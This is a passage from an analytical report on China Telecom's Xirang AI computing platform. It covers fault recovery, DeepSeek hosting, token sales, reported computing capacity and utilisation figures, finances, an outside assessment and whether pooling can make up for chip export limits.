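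TeleAI's experience suggests that locating faults was harder than that. Its engineers had trouble interpreting error codes and finding the machine where a problem had started, even though the cluster was available more than 99% of the time each week and its longest uninterrupted run lasted 288 hours. They also classified 31% of the hardware failures as "others", so a system that handles five kinds of fault may miss many failures.

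Some of the recovery technology probably comes from Huawei. Huawei's *Application Scenario*, a page on resumable training, describes the same problem of engineers searching for faults by hand, and MindCluster has its own function for resuming training. A fault in the network between accelerators may not affect the job, so the system normally waits 30 minutes before it steps in, according to Huawei's *Recovery Time (MindSpore)*. To detect such faults within a minute, Tianyi Cloud must use a "watchdog" function that shortens the wait, or monitoring of its own.

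### One model, one cluster

Each documented TeleChat and Xing 4 run took place within a single cluster. Tianyi Cloud calls Xirang China's first cloud platform for full pre-training on a single cluster of 10,000 domestic accelerators. China Telecom describes its four large clusters as "capable of integrated resource scheduling", but this may only mean that one system can send separate jobs to each of them.

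Cloud schedulers typically tie each training job to one region, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026). The start-up that trained its model in Guizhou and the 2023 trial with eastern data both sent a whole job to a distant centre. China Telecom's 100 km experiment with Huawei came closer to splitting a run, but it measured the link. None of these cases shows Xirang training one large model across several sites or owners.

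### Hosting DeepSeek's models

Running a finished model is easier to spread across the country than training one, because each data centre can hold its own copy and answer requests independently. Demand for running models jumped in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. China Telecom was the first of the three state operators to offer DeepSeek's models, putting them on Xirang in early February, according to RCR Wireless' *Chinese telcos quickly integrate DeepSeek into their infrastructure*. The other two soon followed, according to an industry ministry announcement reported in Cao's *China's 3 big telecoms operators rush to integrate DeepSeek models*.

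Tianyi Cloud demonstrated its service in a livestream on 8 February. According to Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云“国家队”出手,让DeepSeek服务器不再繁忙!* (2025), Xirang had DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter R1 in two versions, one for Chinese chips and one for "mainstream" hardware, which probably means Nvidia. It also had DeepSeek's V3 on Ascend chips, and two smaller models, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1.

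DeepSeek made the models, Huawei made the Ascend chips, and Tianyi Cloud added the inference engine, the software that runs a model efficiently and returns its answers. At one byte per parameter, R1 fills 671 GB of memory, far more than a single accelerator had at the time, so the engine must divide the model among many chips and coordinate them.

Customers could use DeepSeek in several ways, the simplest being to send requests to a copy that Tianyi Cloud ran. Tianyi Cloud gave every user 25 million tokens free for two weeks and made the interface compatible with OpenAI's, so that existing programs could connect easily.

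Customers could also run their own copy of DeepSeek on a machine they found through the scheduler, which drew on more than 50 partners. A development machine cost 1.69 yuan an hour in a promotion, according to Tianyi Cloud's *天翼云“息壤”算力互联调度平台,打造DeepSeek深度应用新体验* (2025). That is about half the hourly list price of a single Nvidia A10, so the offer is very unlikely to have included enough hardware for the full R1. For organisations that wanted to keep everything on their own premises, Tianyi Cloud sold servers with Chinese chips and DeepSeek already installed.

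The customers Tianyi Cloud named, including Sinopec, China Railway Materials and the city of Dongguan, were mostly state bodies. Sinopec had tested DeepSeek on imported and Chinese hardware. Tianyi Cloud reported that the local government in Horgos, a city on the border with Kazakhstan, used Xirang to answer companies' questions about policy and handle their applications.

The most detail on speed comes from the Dongguan project, in which the city's government data bureau installed the full R1 on Ascend hardware for tasks such as summarising meetings, writing code and analysing data. Tianyi Cloud says in *按下政务服务“加速键”,天翼云×DeepSeek赋能东莞智慧政务建设* (2025) that it made the model run four times as fast as the original version and cut deployment costs by 75%. These could be the same improvement stated twice, since a system four times as fast needs a quarter of the machines for the same work. Part of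 the gain came from quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits and can make its answers slightly less accurate.

Tianyi Cloud also promised responses in around a hundred milliseconds. This must be the delay before an answer begins, because a reasoning model takes much longer to finish one. The company did not publish how many tokens per second the system generated or how many people it could serve at once, so its speed can't be compared with other providers'.

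Tianyi Cloud's *培育新质生产力 天翼云“息壤”筑牢国产 AI 生态* (2025) calls Xirang the first "operator-grade" cloud platform in China to run DeepSeek entirely on domestic technology. "Operator-grade" seems to restrict the comparison to telecoms operators.

### Selling tokens

In 2026, Chinese telecom operators began selling access to models much as they sell mobile data. *Wang Hongwei* (2026), a Tongji University interview with one of its economists, reports that China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom had all launched token packages for individuals and companies by July. China Telecom says its packages were the first available nationwide. In mid-2026, Tianyi Cloud advertised a "Token Plan" from 9.9 yuan.

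This was mainly a commercial change for Xirang. Tianyi Cloud now lists "Token service" as a Xirang product, alongside training and inference. It has a catalogue of models, a page for trying them out and a page for connecting programs to them. The DeepSeek service of early 2025 already had all three.

China Telecom has a separate platform for large models, Xingchen TokenHub, which offered 142 of them by mid-2026. That figure can be mistaken for Xirang's because the company presents the two platforms as a pair. China Telecom describes TokenHub as part of its model layer and Xirang as part of the platform layer beneath it. TokenHub brings together models from different developers, directs requests to suitable ones and manages AI agents, according to Huanqiu (2026).

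If a company's chatbot receives an easy question and then a hard one, TokenHub could send the first to a small, cheap model and the second to a larger one, while Xirang supplies the machines for both. The two products overlap, though, because Xirang also has its own model catalogue and token service.

Running a model suits a scattered network far better than training one does. A question of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so sending it to a distant data centre costs almost nothing, and the extra delay is small compared with the time a large model takes to write its answer.

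Buyers can also compare providers better than they could in 2025. Huanqiu's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026) reports that in June 2026 CAICT launched a service that continuously tests more than 100 models on over 30 platforms. It measures how often requests succeed, how long the first token takes and how quickly the rest follow. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, pointed out that tokens from different models also differ greatly in quality. A package of a million tokens may therefore be good or poor value, depending on the model.

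## How much computing power does Xirang reach, and what do outsiders make of it?

China Telecom says Xirang reached more than 118.8 EFLOPS of AI computing power in mid-2026. The company owned 70.8 EFLOPS of this, and the rest was in connected centres owned by others. A customer cannot rent the whole amount, because China Telecom trains its own models on some of its machines and its partners have their own customers.

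### Whose machines are they?

China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) reports the first figure in the company's results, which is that Xirang has access to 22 EFLOPS from 39 partners. This excludes the company's own 21 EFLOPS, which the announcement lists separately. Starting with its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the company has published a combined total, so readers have to subtract its own capacity to get the partners' share. All figures in the table are in EFLOPS.

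| Date | Total | China Telecom's own | Partners' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 43 (own plus partners') | 21 | 22 |
| End of 2024 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| Mid-2025 | 77 | 43 | 34 |
| End of 2025 | 91 (published in March 2026) | 46 | about 45 |
| Mid-2026 | over 118.8 | 70.8 | about 48 |

In the first half of 2026, China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own computing power, while its partners' capacity rose by about 3 EFLOPS. By these figures, China Telecom's own capacity accounted for nearly 90% of the platform's growth.

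The dates do not quite match, however. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives the 91 EFLOPS figure "as of now", in a statement dated 24 March 2026. If the company had already switched on some new machines by then, its partners accounted for less than 45 of the 91 EFLOPS and added more than 3 EFLOPS in the spring.

The two-year record is safer to rely on than a shorter one. Over that period, China Telecom's own capacity grew by about 50 EFLOPS and its partners' by about 26, so the partners' share of the total fell from about half to 40%. During 2025, however, the partners added about 18 EFLOPS and China Telecom only 11.

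A company release carried by PR Newswire (2025) confirms the partners' figure for early 2025, more than 27 EFLOPS from 50 partners. But it puts "self-built" capacity at 21 EFLOPS, while the annual results from the same month give 35 EFLOPS. The lower figure may date from mid-2024, or it may cover only Tianyi Cloud rather than the whole group.

The average partner supplied a little over half an EFLOPS in both 2024 counts. At 16-bit precision, that is roughly the computing power of 1,700 Nvidia A100s, enough for many businesses but far less than a cluster of 10,000 accelerators provides.

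### What the total leaves out

China Telecom does not state the numerical precision behind its EFLOPS figures, and the 2024 footnote only spells out the abbreviation. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. The 118.8 EFLOPS could therefore equal about 380,000 A100s if the company counts 16-bit operations, or about 190,000 if it counts 8-bit ones.

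The missing precision also makes any comparison with the national total less reliable. Xinhua reported that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in June 2026, but it did not state the precision either. Xirang's total would be 5.4% of that, and China Telecom's own machines 3.2%. If the company counts 8-bit operations and the ministry 16-bit ones, the true shares are half as large.

Xinhua's figure is 177% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in mid-2025. Xirang's 77 EFLOPS were then almost 10% of the national total. Over the next year, the platform's capacity grew by more than half but its share nearly halved, unless the ministry has started counting machines it used to leave out. The government wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's 2030 ICT Plan focus*. Xirang would have to reach over 500 EFLOPS by then to keep its present share.

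Even a well-defined total would measure the machines' peak capacity, not how much customers use them through Xirang. Suppose a city's AI centre with one EFLOPS joins the platform. The total immediately rises by that amount. If the centre's existing tenants occupy 70% of the accelerators, 0.3 EFLOPS is left to rent. If Xirang finds customers for half of that, and their programs run at a third of the chips' peak speed, Xirang has brought the centre 0.05 EFLOPS of actual computing, a twentieth of what the centre added to the total.

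The total hours that jobs run on partners' machines would be a better measure of a scheduler than its connected capacity, but China Telecom does not publish that figure.

### What does 94% utilisation mean?

China Telecom also reports that "the utilisation rate of intelligent computing reached 94%" in the first half of 2026. The figure appears in a sentence about its four clusters of 10,000 accelerators, in a passage on its own supply. It may cover those clusters or all 70.8 EFLOPS, but probably not the partners' machines. The company does not define the rate or say whether 94% is an average or a peak.

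The figure is most likely the share of accelerators that customers have rented or reserved. That measure counts a chip as busy even when it is waiting. In the earlier Gansu example, accelerators that wait 11 hours for data and then work for 24 would count as busy the whole time, but they would be calculating for only 68% of it.

Chips also run well below their peak speed while calculating. Training China Telecom's TeleChat2 model used about 34% of the theoretical speed of its largest cluster, which is normal at that scale. If 94% of the company's 70.8 EFLOPS were in use at that efficiency, it would deliver about 23 EFLOPS.

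Revenue gives a rough indication of demand for the machines. China Telecom's income from intelligent computing rose by 95% in the first half of 2026. The company's own capacity, averaged over the half-year, was about 50% higher than in the same period of 2025, so revenue per EFLOPS rose by roughly 30%. Higher prices or the resale of partners' capacity could explain part of this, but the increase is consistent with customers using a larger share of the company's capacity.

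If the 94% utilisation figure is accurate, only about 4 EFLOPS of China Telecom's own capacity were free. That would explain why the company is building so fast. It would also leave Xirang little room to improve the use of those machines, because a scheduler helps most by finding work for idle ones. Any large reserve must be with the partners, whose utilisation is unknown.

### Idle centres and the national market

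Many Chinese data centres do seem to have had spare capacity. The 2025 Tom's Hardware article on the plan to sell surplus computing power put utilisation at many of the new centres at only 20–30%. Local governments and companies had rushed to build them, often before they had customers. This is compatible with China Telecom's 94%, since the machines belong to different owners. A national operator with a large sales force can fill its centres more easily than a small city can.

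The government's answer to idle machines is the interconnection programme, which should let distant customers find them. Customers also care more about usable capacity than they used to, according to Shang Mingdong, whom Xinhua quoted in September 2026. He co-founded DataCanvas, an AI computing company that sells help with making capacity usable.

The market seems to be growing. Xinhua reported that the national platform had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers by September 2026, about twice as many providers as in July 2025. But these are registrations, and a company can register without ever running a job on someone else's machines.

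Inner Mongolia is an example of how a place far from customers can attract business without much help from a scheduler. Xinhua lists its advantages: clean electricity at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, natural cooling for ten months of the year, and a network delay to Beijing of no more than 5 milliseconds. Twenty of China's 30 largest private computing companies have set up there. A remote centre without these advantages may remain empty even if it is highly visible on a national platform.

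None of this shows whether the surplus has shrunk. National capacity has almost tripled since mid-2025. Demand for AI may have put both the old and new machines to use, or the new ones may have added to the surplus. The ministry should be able to settle the question with its nationwide monitoring if it publishes utilisation by region and type of owner.

### China Telecom's finances and US security concerns

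China Telecom's cloud revenue, which includes both ordinary cloud services and AI, has grown more slowly since Xirang became its "first technology". It rose by 20.4% in the first half of 2024 and by 17.1% over the full year. In 2025 it reached 120.7 billion yuan, about 6% more than in 2024. Growth recovered to 7.8% in the first half of 2026.

The group's net profit fell 14.9% in the same half-year, according to The Standard's *China Telecom interim profit down 15pc slashes dividend by 11pc* (2026). China Telecom says that a change in how value-added tax applies to its services distorts the comparison, and that profit grew on a comparable basis. It does not report Xirang's revenue, so investors can't tell whether the platform pays for itself.

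Foreign governments have other worries about the company. In October 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission revoked the licence of its American subsidiary, arguing that the Chinese state could use it to spy on or disrupt American communications. The subsidiary denied this but lost its court challenge in 2022. The case was about telecoms services and did not involve Xirang.

### An outside assessment of Xirang

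The most detailed independent look at the platform is a 2026 analysis of Tianyi Cloud, written for buyers by BTW Media, a technology news site. It draws on contracts, product manuals, procurement notices and company filings. The site did not run any jobs on Xirang, and it treats missing information as something to ask for, not as proof of a fault.

BTW Media reports that on 3 February 2026, Tianyi Cloud told users of Yunxiao, an earlier AI computing service, that it would stop sales and renewals on 25 March and end the service for existing customers on 25 August. It asked them to back up their data. The company explained that it was merging Yunxiao and another product, Huiju, with Xirang in a single system.

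BTW Media accepts that explanation and does not read the closure as a retreat from AI. But customers who had written scripts or operating procedures for Yunxiao still had to move. They had seven weeks' notice before renewals ended and less than seven months' notice in all, which would have been especially hard for teams in the middle of long projects. The site advises buyers to have the contract specify a minimum notice period, migration help and continued security updates for any service that closes.

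Its second concern is dependence on one supplier. The same group may provide a customer's network line, machines, technical support and backup site. This is convenient, but one failure or dispute can affect all of them. Leaving is also difficult, because the customer has to rebuild access rules, encryption keys, monitoring and programs written for Tianyi Cloud's interfaces.

Tianyi Cloud has several features that could make it easier for customers to leave. Its storage uses a widely supported standard, it sells a tool that copies files between its cloud and competitors', and Triless is meant to free users from particular hardware and software. BTW Media found in the manuals that the copying tool transfers only the latest version of each file by default. BTW Media also regards Triless as an aspiration until customers have moved a model, its checkpoints and the surrounding workflow between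 different accelerators without rebuilding them.

Large buyers can also negotiate. When Tianyi Cloud won a central government contract in January 2024, the criteria included migration, data destruction and compensation for poor service. A start-up that rents a few accelerators online is unlikely to get such terms.

BTW Media notes that the failure recovery times Tianyi Cloud advertises are neither a public benchmark nor a general guarantee. It proposes that buyers deliberately stop a machine, slow the storage, cut a network connection and use up a quota during a real training job, then measure how much useful progress the job makes. This test is stricter than timing the arrival of a replacement machine, because it also counts the work lost since the last checkpoint.

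According to the site, Xirang's national reach is also much less useful to customers that must restrict which machines hold their data. A hospital or government office, for example, may have to keep its data in one province or on machines with a certain owner. It would then have to limit which sites Xirang can choose and check afterwards where the job ran.

### Certificates, rankings and awards

Tianyi Cloud and its parent, China Telecom, have received many honours, but few of the judges are independent of them. CAICT certified Xirang's scheduling in 2023, the same year it launched a national scheduling platform with China Telecom, and it also promotes the interconnection programme. Li Wei, a deputy head of CAICT's cloud computing institute, told Xinhua in October 2026 that the national network would help industries adopt AI and bring new business in tokens and cloud computers. CAICT knows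 the technology well, and its certificates are reasonable evidence that Xirang has the listed functions, but not that it outperforms its rivals.

The state-asset regulator, which represents the state as China Telecom's owner, gave a Grade A to a cloud research programme led by the company. China Telecom also claims to be first in China's "computing power interconnection scheduling market", citing CCID Consulting, which belongs to a research centre under the industry ministry. The company does not report the size of that market or its own share.

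IDC, an American market research firm with less at stake, ranked China Telecom second in China for public cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The ranking confirms that the company has a large cloud business, but most of that business has little to do with scheduling AI jobs across data centres with different owners.

Other honours went to related projects rather than to Xirang itself. China Telecom shared in a first prize in the national science awards as a participant in Pengcheng Cloud Brain, an AI computing system in Shenzhen. It also reports that its cloud operating system, running on ARM processors, set a world record in SPEC Cloud, a public benchmark for cloud infrastructure. This record is more informative than most of the prizes because it is a measured result.

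A 2025 security assessment was similarly narrow. According to BTW Media, a state certification centre checked Tianyi Cloud's system for managing several clouds on the company's government and financial clouds, and passed it. The certificate may not cover jobs sent to a partner's data centre.

### Can pooling make up for missing chips?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI accelerators to China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by combining many of them in clusters. Compute pooling extends this idea from one site to many. China Telecom's 2025 interim results describe work with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on DeepLink, a technology for training a model across distant sites and different chips, but include no measurements of it.

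Anton Shilov's doubts about merging Nvidia and Huawei data centres apply to Xirang, as do the limits of long-distance links. How much they matter depends on what the pooled computing power is used for.

Pooling can get more work out of the chips China already has. Suppose that 25% of the partners' 48 EFLOPS were in use, in line with the reports of idle centres, and that Xirang raised this to 75%. That would add 24 EFLOPS of used capacity without any new accelerators, almost as much as China Telecom built in the first half of 2026. Pooling is well suited to running trained models and to small training jobs that fit in one centre.

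When a company wants to train one very large model, fifty centres with half an EFLOPS each are a poor substitute for a single large cluster, even though they total 25 EFLOPS. For that purpose, China Telecom needs more chips in one place, or better ones.

China has mostly chosen to build new computing capacity. Its AI computing capacity grew by about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026, nearly twelve times the total that Xirang reaches. China Telecom has also built capacity, on a smaller scale, and has bought stakes in two Chinese accelerator designers, Moore Threads and MetaX.
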